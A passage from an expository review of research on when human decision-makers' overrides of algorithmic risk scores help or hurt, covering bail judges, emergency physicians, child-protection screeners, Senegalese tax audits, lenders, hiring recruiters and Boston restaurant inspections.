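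The results of the judge's and the algorithm's decisions differ only because of the defendants they disagree about. Suppose both would release the same 700 defendants, 105 of whom offend or miss court. The judge also releases 100 people with high scores, and 39 of them offend or miss court. The algorithm would instead release 100 people with lower scores, and 20 of them would offend or miss court. The court's records include the 105 and the 39, but not the 20, because the judge kept those 100 people in jail.

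A careless researcher might apply the 15 percent misconduct rate of the 700 released low scorers to all 800. That gives 120 cases instead of 125, so the judge's discretion seems to raise the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points instead of 2.4. The error makes the judge look worse because it leaves out the somewhat higher risk of the low scorers the judge jailed.

Assuming the best or the worst about detained defendants does not help much either. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none of them would have committed misconduct if released, then that all of them would have, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

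### Filling in the missing outcomes

The way the court assigns cases narrows this range. The court operates around the clock, and about 60 judges rotate through its shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it is largely random which judge decides the case. The researchers confirmed that, within shifts, different judges saw defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

Each judge gets a comparable draw of the defendants whose scores fall below a given cutoff. If one judge released everyone in their draw, that judge's misconduct rate for the group would be exactly what the algorithm would have had at that cutoff, with no outcomes missing. Such a judge usually exists at low cutoffs but may not at higher ones, so the researchers plot a point for each judge, with the share of the group the judge released on one axis and the misconduct rate among those released on the other.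 They fit a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent.

The line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those the tool recommended releasing. Repeating this at a series of cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier proposed a method called contraction, which also uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when the judge sees information that is missing from the data, the data alone can narrow a comparison between human and algorithm only to a range, so a more precise comparison is hard to make without an added assumption.

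Angelova and colleagues have to assume that the line continues in the same direction where there are few or no judges. They also assume that a judge who is lenient on one shift is lenient on others. They do not have to assume that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct, which would have ruled out the differences they were looking for. A common method for studying randomly assigned judges does, in effect, make that assumption.

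The method also depends on judges pursuing the outcome that the researchers measure. A judge who worries about violence and cares little about missed court dates could look unskilled without being so. The researchers repeated the analysis with missed court dates alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society, and got similar results. They also analyzed defendants separately by race, age, education level and charge, in case judges were favoring some group for reasons the law does not allow. In every subgroup, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Child protection has no single outcome of this kind, so the method cannot be applied unchanged to a hotline.

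### How the judges did

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants, and judges released more than half of them anyway. They also detained 12 percent of those the tool recommended releasing. Altogether, they overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The researchers calculate that releasing the same number of people by score would have prevented about 300 offenses and missed court dates a year. The city's tool is a simple points system, and 95 percent of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same features.

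Nearly 70 percent of the judges also did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This result is much less certain, because its standard error is 14 points and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to almost all of them. It also depends heavily on where the fitted line ends, which gives the estimated misconduct rate if every defendant were released. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. The line ended at 14.7 percent, which implies that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges had on average jailed the safer defendants. Had the line ended two points higher, which is within its margin of error, the implied rate would be about 21 percent, and the judges would have jailed the riskier ones. When the researchers fitted a curve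 instead of a straight line, it ended at 13.5 percent, which implies an implausibly low misconduct rate of about 2 percent among the detained.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust because it relies more on defendants with low scores. For these groups, there is generally a judge who released everyone, so the line needs little extrapolation. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favorable to the judges about the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

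The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. This is the study's main evidence that overrides can rest on useful information, but the estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the data do not firmly rule out a share close to zero. For most individual judges, the estimates are also too noisy to show whether they belong to this group.

There is better evidence that the differences between judges are more than luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and measured performance in each. When the earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in the later cases was about 0.7 points above it on average. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this could easily be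 a coincidence, because it was the only clear association among the eight characteristics the researchers tried and was barely statistically significant.

### Is outside information the reason?

A judge with a low misconduct rate may have known something the algorithm did not, or may have made better use of the facts both had. To separate these explanations, Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups. They called judges low-skill if there was at least a 90 percent chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group could therefore include judges who probably did worse than the algorithm, such as one with an 85 percent chance of having done so. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges were 3.5 points above it.

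The two groups treated the shared facts similarly. They overrode about equally often and at the same levels of risk. At a given score, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole, and slightly more likely to release someone charged with a drug offense.

The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the features available to the algorithm, and estimated the misconduct rate if each group had consistently followed its model. The two models' rates were almost identical, and a little above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This is partly because the researchers had sorted the judges into groups by their results. But since the two models' rates were so similar, consistent use of the shared facts cannot explain the difference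 between the groups. It must come from something else the judges did, or from chance.

The obvious candidate is the rest of the pretrial report. Judges in this city usually make up their minds from the report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. The researchers coded many of the details that the algorithm did not use and found several differences:

- Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct.
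- Low-skill judges were more likely to release people whom an officer had flagged for aggravating factors, or whose charge involved violence against an adult. Both facts did predict misconduct.

This is direct evidence that some judges pick better signals from the same written information, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls it suggestive because the sample of judges is small.

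However, the details in the report explain only a little of the gap. Of the low-skill judges' 3.5 excess points, the imitator with the algorithm's features accounted for 0.7, and adding the other details raised this to 1.0. The other 2.5 points look like inconsistency, meaning decisions that follow no pattern in anything the researchers could code. Inconsistency cannot explain why the high-skill judges did well, and the imitator with the added details reproduced very little of their advantage. If these judges learned nearly everything they knew from the report, a model given the same report should have come closer to matching them. They may have responded to details or combinations of details that the coding missed, or learned something in the brief hearing.

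High-skill judges may also have done more than predict misconduct. At the same risk score, they were 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial, 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to require money. Angelova and colleagues regard the choice of conditions as another use of outside information, because a judge has to know what a defendant needs or can afford. But if supervision and treatment themselves prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release, and the same-rate comparison cannot separate that effect from skill at prediction.

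Judges also seem to react to information that should not matter. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case has nothing to do with the defendants who come next. Yet judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The drop fell mainly on people with low scores, and the misconduct rate among those released hardly changed, so the judges do not seem to have become better at spotting danger.

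Low-skill judges accounted for the drop in release rates. Their rate fell by 5.6 points on average, and by about 12 points at its lowest, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The high-skill judges' rate barely moved. Both averages have standard errors of 2.2 points, so the contrast between the groups is less certain than the drop itself. The pattern still suggests that the better judges do better partly because they ignore some things.

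Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey on how much various factors matter when they decide whether to require money for release. High-skill judges were more likely to give weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while low-skill judges were more likely to give weight to demographics, chiefly race. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. These answers fit the court data, but with 28 judges the differences are barely significant. The survey also covered only the decision to require money, not the decision to release, and it relied on judges' own beliefs about what they do.

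Angelova and colleagues found that judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk. The low-skill judges therefore do not appear to have been trading accuracy for racial fairness.

### Testing for information instead of accuracy

The same-rate comparison measures the net effect of everything a judge does differently from the algorithm. A judge who makes ten good overrides and twenty bad ones will do worse than the algorithm overall, and the average will hide the good ones. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a narrower test of whether a worker's decisions contain any useful information that is absent from the features, however badly the worker uses it.

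They use a small model to show that an expert can have information the algorithm lacks and still predict less accurately. Let the outcome be Y = X + V + noise, where the algorithm has only X and the expert has both X and V. The algorithm's best prediction is X. The expert registers only whether X and V are each positive or negative, and adds some noise. With suitable numbers, the algorithm is much more accurate, even after the expert's predictions are rescaled in the best possible way. But the expert still knows the sign of V, which no algorithm could extract from X.

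Write D for the worker's decision. If the worker adds nothing, D and Y must be independent once X is known, which statisticians write as Y ⊥ D | X. In other words, among cases with the same features, the worker's decisions should bear no relation to what happens later. The test works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the worker's actual decisions on these pairs.
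3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions are as good as the real ones.

If the worker cannot tell the two cases in a pair apart, swapping the decisions between them should not make results worse on average. If the real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled versions, the worker must have been using information outside the model's features. Irrelevant information, such as a football result, does not pass this test because it is unrelated to the outcome.

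Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Physicians often use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to help decide whether to admit such patients. The score runs from 0 to 23 and adds up points for nine features, including blood tests, blood pressure and fainting. It does not include the use of blood thinners, which makes severe bleeding more likely and which a physician can ask about.

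The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42 percent of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the physicians with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
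|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

At the same admission rate, the physicians and the score are about equally accurate. Physicians admitted 86 percent of patients, about a quarter of the way from the first rule's admission rate to the second's. A rule that admitted that share would be right about 55 percent of the time, as the physicians were. Alur and colleagues conclude that the score is arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the rules that look much better also admit far fewer patients, and the one with the most correct decisions sends home more than a quarter of the people who go on to have a bad outcome.

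The swapping test gave a clearer result. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine features, most swaps changed nothing, usually because the physicians had admitted both patients or both had the same outcome. The swap mattered in 44 pairs, where the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. They had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance. No model using only those nine features, however sophisticated, could have told the patients in each pair apart.

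The result may partly reflect how the researchers defined a bad outcome. They counted an urgent hospital procedure as one, and patients normally have to be admitted to get it. If a physician admits one of two equally ill patients, that patient may have a procedure while the other recovers at home, and the physician will seem to have chosen well. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small in their study because they could see whether discharged patients came back and a different specialist usually decides on the procedure. They acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. This would be a serious flaw in child protection, where an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal.

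Passing the test also does not mean that the physicians should override the score more often. The 44 informative pairs are a small fraction of the total, and the test does not measure how much decisions could improve. Nor does it show what the physicians knew. They may have asked about blood thinners, or noticed something in the records that a fuller model could easily include. If race or poverty helped predict the outcome among patients with the same features, a physician who relied on them would also pass.

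A worker who fails the test may still have good information, because the test may have too few pairs to detect it. With only 100 pairs, the evidence on these same physicians fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Close matches also become scarce when a model uses many features. The Douglas County model has 460 inputs, so hardly any two families would be alike on all of them. A researcher could match families on the score alone, but then a caseworker might pass by reading the file better than the model does, without any outside information. With the Allegheny tool, a technical fault showed screeners some wrong scores, so researchers could check whether screeners overrode those scores more often.

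## When did overrides improve outcomes?

From its launch in August 2016 through December 2017, the Allegheny tool had a fault that affected scores. When a screener ran the model, the software sometimes read a zero where the county's records held another value. A family with several earlier investigations could therefore be scored as if it had none. The county later disclosed the fault, which gave researchers a set of real maltreatment reports with wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors themselves.

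*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score shown to the screener with the correct score, recalculated afterwards. A longer paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, covered 10,946 reports from these months. The displayed score was too low in a little over half of them, too high in about a quarter and correct in the rest. Most errors were small. Some were unrelated to the fault, because staff may change details after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator is.

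### Catching scores that were too low

Screeners did not rely only on the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 percent of the reports that should have scored higher, but only about 30 percent of the others.

The fault also removed warnings. Of the 2,849 reports whose predicted removal score should have triggered a "mandatory" flag, 1,958 did not have one. Staff sent these for investigation about as often as the flagged reports. Most still showed a fairly high score, which may explain part of this result, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Few of these decisions were overrides in the strict sense, because the county made no recommendation on reports without a flag.

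The fault did not affect what screeners heard on the call or the family history they could look up in the county's data system. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded them that they did not need to check the records.

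The screeners in this episode were therefore relying only partly on information from outside the model. The model's features included a family's past investigations, and a repaired database would have supplied them. In the notation of the bail study, screeners who noticed those investigations in the file were correcting X, the model's inputs, while those who relied on the call were adding V, information the model lacked. It is not possible to tell from the data how much each source contributed.

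The county's decisions after the investigations suggest that the screeners were right to worry. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. This measure covers only investigated families, and it depends on the judgment of county staff, not on harm to the child.

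A larger problem is that the fault was not random. Reading zeros distorts scores most for families with long histories, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other details of the case. Even among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low. Screeners who had only worked out the correct score would have treated the two groups alike. The families with understated scores were probably in more trouble than the correct score implied, so screeners who never looked at the score might have produced a similar pattern.

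Screeners still paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, the share of reports they sent for investigation rose from 65 to 77 percent among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest. Because most of the flags never appeared, Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have drawn screeners' attention to family history in general.

There is less evidence that screeners caught scores that were too high. They treated most of these reports much like others with the same displayed score, except at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff investigated 57 percent of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66 percent of all flagged reports, and concluded that staff were more likely to override a mistaken flag. But these families were at lower risk, so their rate should be lower anyway. In the later paper, the researchers compared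 wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports. Staff investigated the flagged ones more often, and those investigations led to services less often. This comparison rests on only 41 reports, and its results did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Still, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the flags on these reports.

A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, looked at Maryland cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence. It found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake, but became more lenient toward violent offenders when the mistake made the recommendation too low.

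### A randomized trial in Colorado

The Allegheny data come from screeners using a broken tool, but *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested the effect of giving workers one that functioned normally. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about six social workers in one of Colorado's largest counties could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The researchers assigned families to the two groups at random, and a family stayed in its group if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports.

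The score was the same kind as Douglas County's and also left out the current allegation. At each meeting, one team member read out the allegation, and another looked up the score if it was available. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to follow the score or even consult it, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

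Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the teams had used. They focused on the 3,431 children reported in the first year, to allow time for later harm to appear. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries, and children in the group with scores averaged 0.06 fewer, a reduction of 29 percent. Given the standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. An index combining five kinds of hospital visit also fell, by 0.06 standard deviations. They had not planned to restrict the hospital analysis to the first year, but they got similar results with all the children.

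The teams achieved this by choosing differently among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated when it was visible. When teams had the score, the children they screened out came to less harm later, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6 percent when they did not. The investigators did not normally know the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

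Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on the current allegation. As evidence, they counted words in the meeting notes. Teams with the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". They were also 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody, though this result was only marginally significant.

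These counts are weaker evidence for the explanation than they seem. The list of time words includes "past", "history" and "previous" as well as "new" and "current", so teams may have talked more about the old records that the score summarized. The researchers also chose the word groups after two open-ended methods of text analysis found no pattern. Another result fits the explanation better. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Teams would gain most from extra time and attention in these cases.

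When teams saw the score may also have mattered. The teams in the trial saw it after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated, when it could still affect the questions they asked. Douglas County, where a similar score hardly ever changed a decision, told teams to look at the score only after they had formed a view.

### Who benefited in the trial

Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had worse results on the harm index than other children. With the score, these gaps shrank by 50 to 80 percent. None of the four reductions was statistically significant on its own, but together they were strong evidence that at least one gap had changed.

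The score also changed which Black children the teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, while teams with the tool investigated both at about the same rate. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score made workers confident enough to close cases they would otherwise have investigated because of assumptions about Black children. They found no clear sign that these children came to more harm, but they had too few cases to rule it out. Only 170 Black children took part in the trial, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

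### The missing algorithm-only group

The trial measured the effect of showing teams a score, not the effect of letting them override it. Teams in both groups could investigate or close a case as they saw fit, and the groups differed only in whether they could see the score. Seeing it could have helped children even if every departure from the score was a mistake. Testing whether the teams' own judgment added anything would require comparing their decisions with those of a rule that simply follows the score. The researchers could not include a group that followed such a rule because state law requires some investigations and forbids others, whatever the score.

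They estimated its results from the group without scores instead:

1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the rule would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share as the teams.
2. Where the rule and the team agreed, they used the harm that hospitals had actually recorded.
3. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation. This favors the algorithm.
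4. Where only the rule would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

With realistic benefits, teams that had the score did better than the rule, even on these generous assumptions. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The method also assumes that an investigation reduces every child's hospital visits by the same amount, though not below zero, so any ability workers have to tell which families an investigation would help doesn't count in their favor. Grimon and Mills describe worker and algorithm as complementary. There is good evidence that the two together do better than workers alone, but much less that they do better than the algorithm alone.

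Determining which children would be investigated under the rule is easier, because it requires only sorting them by score. Following the rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without scores investigated. Estimated harm to these groups was still no lower under the rule than when teams had the score.

Grimon and Mills's second analysis is closer to the question of overrides because it looked at children whom the teams screened out despite high scores. When teams could not see the score, the children they screened out with a score of 20 later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, harm among such children was 0.44 standard deviations lower, although this estimate too just missed the usual threshold for significance. Teams closed about the same share of these cases with or without the score,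 so seeing it seems to have helped them choose which high-scoring cases were safe to close.

The researchers also considered requiring an investigation for every score of 20. The rule would have increased investigations by a fifth, mostly by adding children who came to little more harm than average. This is the trial's best evidence for letting workers depart from a high score. It comes from teams that had both seen the score and discussed the allegation, so it does not justify ignoring the tool.

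### Scores in the morning only

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied another large county in the western United States, which introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports. Because of a technical limitation, they could see the score at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. The county set no cutoff score for an investigation and told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information.

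The researchers conclude that the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, with no change for high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though more teams used the score. With all controls included, the estimated reductions for low and medium scores were only marginally significant, at about 7 percentage points larger than any change at the very lowest scores.

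Even this modest result is doubtful. Haim and Vaithianathan set out to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones in the earlier period. They could therefore compare mornings with afternoons only after the launch, and the two differed in other ways. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, the reverse of the estimated effect, although the average risk score was the same. The results for children are also unclear, since one comparison links use of the score to fewer repeat reports within two years and another links it to more.

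In the study, the teams' decisions did not predict which children would later be removed from home, and a rule based on the score would have predicted removal better. This comparison favors the model, because its developers trained it to predict removal, while the teams were legally required to look for imminent danger. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that teams should depart from the score when a report contains new information, and otherwise rely on it more. They did not test whether departures based on new information turned out well.

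### Choosing tax audits in Senegal

Tax audits provide clearer evidence for discretion. A tax authority can audit only some firms and wants to find those that evade the most tax. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues persuaded Senegal's tax administration to have inspectors choose half of the firms in its annual audit program in their usual way and an algorithm choose the other half (*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). The algorithm checked for inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' own tax declarations and in data from third parties (*How To Target Enforcement*, 2021).

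The researchers were unsure in advance whether inspectors' discretion would improve on the algorithm. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018) explains that discretion lets inspectors use "soft" information, meaning things they know about a firm that no database records, but risks misjudgment, bias and corruption. The trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr 2019), likewise notes that inspectors' private information could be valuable but that relying on it would make room for discrimination.

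The inspectors did at least as well as the algorithm, and probably better. In one version of the results, audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion. The estimated advantage varies a lot between versions. Bachas and colleagues elsewhere put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89 percent. A summary by Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected similar amounts, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. In 2021 the researchers reported similar rates of evasion in both sets of cases, but higher fines from the inspectors' cases because inspectors picked larger firms.

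The last result is a reason to be careful about crediting private information, because a firm's size is not secret and a designer could instruct an algorithm to favor large firms. The lower completion rate may also account for part of the shortfall, since an audit that never takes place detects nothing. If tax officials put less effort into cases that a computer had chosen, the algorithm would look worse than it was. Bachas and colleagues attribute the inspectors' success to their expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Expertise supports discretion in general, but the limits of the data support it only until the tax office has better records.

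The inspectors also did not override any recommendations, because they and the algorithm made separate lists. The experiment therefore shows how good their judgment was on its own, but not what they would have done if they had seen the algorithm's list.

Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied a property tax census in the capital, where either officials or algorithms estimated building values. Compared with valuations by real estate assessors, the algorithms' estimates were more accurate and distributed the tax more fairly, both among similar properties and between cheap and expensive ones. Sarr worked on both experiments, so researchers' general preference for people or algorithms does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a census can record much of what determines a building's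 value, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the relevant facts out of the records.

### Letting lenders adjust a credit score

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) came closest to testing the effect of freedom to override. The researchers worked with a company that supplies lenders with machine-generated credit scores for monthly credit decisions. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider in the company's software that let them adjust the score to reflect their own judgment. The other half continued to see the score without the slider.

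Lenders with the slider departed from the model's recommended credit limits. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders followed these departures. A lender can reduce late payments by refusing credit to doubtful customers, but it would then lose sales. The improvement in both suggests that the lenders moved credit toward customers who could use it and repay it.

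Much of this lending was trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. The supplier may know from the customer's recent orders, or from a phone call, that a late payment was an oversight or that business is picking up. The slider let lenders record this knowledge. But lenders without the slider also made their own decisions, with the score as only one input, so the experiment did not compare discretion with strict adherence to the model. The slider may also have helped by making lenders stop and think about each score.

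*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses loan records from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers alone until 2020, then on an AI model alone, and since mid-2023 on officers who see the model's recommendation (presentation, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, 2026). When officers used more soft information, they added more to profits beyond what the recommendation achieved. A discussant's slides, also titled *The value of Man in AI and Man*, list the kinds of soft information that officers wrote down, including family support, business prospects, referrals and explanations for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem. An officer who has heard the explanation for a lawsuit may have good reason to discount it, even though it looks like a warning in a database.

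Loan officers added less value when their interests conflicted with the lender's. *Rise of the Machines* (2024) reports the same problem in a randomized experiment with car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than those made by human underwriters. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky, complicated ones. The gap was widest near approval thresholds where underwriters had the strongest reasons to put other interests ahead of the lender's.

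Encouraging workers to disagree with the algorithm may also help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were urged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

### What the favorable cases have in common

In the cases that favor discretion, workers had their own source of information about the family or firm, and the tool lacked important information. Allegheny screeners could open the correct file. Colorado teams had heard an allegation that the model did not use. Senegal's algorithm relied partly on declarations from firms that might be cheating, while suppliers could learn about their customers by doing business with them. Teams in the western county also had the current allegation, but nobody has shown that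 their departures from the score improved outcomes.

Having information the model lacks is not enough to beat it. Bail judges read details that the algorithm did not use, but only about 10 percent of them outperformed it. People also do not always have an advantage in difficult cases. The Colorado teams, which combined the score with their own discussion, gained most from it in complicated cases. But underwriters in the car loan experiment, who competed against the algorithm, did worst in complicated cases.

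Workers probably override a model better when they know what it contains, but they can sometimes override it well without knowing. The Colorado teams knew that the score left out the current allegation. Allegheny had told its staff little about the model, but they could still see a long history in a family's file, and they sent many families with understated scores for investigation.

Workers' incentives explain some of the differences between the lending studies. A supplier who gives credit to the wrong customer loses money, whereas an underwriter may gain from approving a bad loan. Incentives explain less in Senegal, where inspectors had opportunities for corruption and still chose productive cases. How easily workers can disagree with the model may matter too. Colorado teams could close a high-scoring case without asking anyone, and the slider made it easy for lenders to depart from the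 model. In Allegheny, the few signs that screeners deferred too much came from reports where they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree.

Overrides may look worse in bail than in the other settings partly because the studies used different tests. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Among the favorable studies, only the one in Senegal directly compared workers with an algorithm, assigning half of the audits to each. Grimon and Mills had to estimate what an algorithm would have done. Bail judges might also have passed the tests used in Allegheny and in the lending study, where screeners only had to outperform a faulty score and lenders with the slider only had to outperform lenders without it.

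## When did overrides make outcomes worse?

A hiring test based on an online questionnaire captures little of what recruiters learn from résumés and interviews. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that gave their recruiters such a test but let them hire whomever they preferred. All the firms were filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry, test grading or call center work. The questionnaire covered skills, personality and reactions to situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate the most promising 48 percent of applicants green, the next 32 percent yellow and the rest red.

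The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so early departures were expensive. After a location introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25 percent longer.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman and colleagues count an exception for each pair of applicants in the same pool where the recruiter hires the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. Green is the top rating, followed by yellow and then red. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible, given the pool and the number of jobs. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs. A recruiter who hires one green and one yellow has chosen the yellow over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have made 16, the maximum, so this recruiter's exception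 rate is 25 percent. The average across the firms was 22 percent.

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicant pools, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) went with 6 to 7 percent shorter stays. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test. The gain was about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate and about 9 percent at a location one standard deviation above it. Recruiters may make many exceptions because they know a lot about applicants, or because they are biased or overconfident. If good information were the only reason, recruiters who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

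This comparison is between recruiters, whereas the bail study compared each judge with an algorithm. It is good evidence that the recruiters who overrode most often chose badly, but a recruiter who made only a few exceptions may have chosen those few well.

The recruiters' best defense is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns down the job and the recruiter then hires a yellow applicant, the hire is counted as an exception even though the recruiter never wanted to make one. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such unwanted exceptions are less likely, and got similar results.

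They also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14 percent longer than the red who was hired first, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, which could be due to chance. This is closer to a direct test of individual exceptions, but it makes the color scores look somewhat better than they are. It includes only the passed-over applicants whom a recruiter eventually chose, and those who were never hired may have been weaker.

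### Choosing restaurants to inspect

Restaurant inspectors in Boston had more time to get to know the restaurants they inspected, since each covered the same ward for two years and many had been in the job for longer. For *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with the city in early 2016 to test two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. One averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The city scores each violation at 1, 2 or 5 points, depending on its severity.

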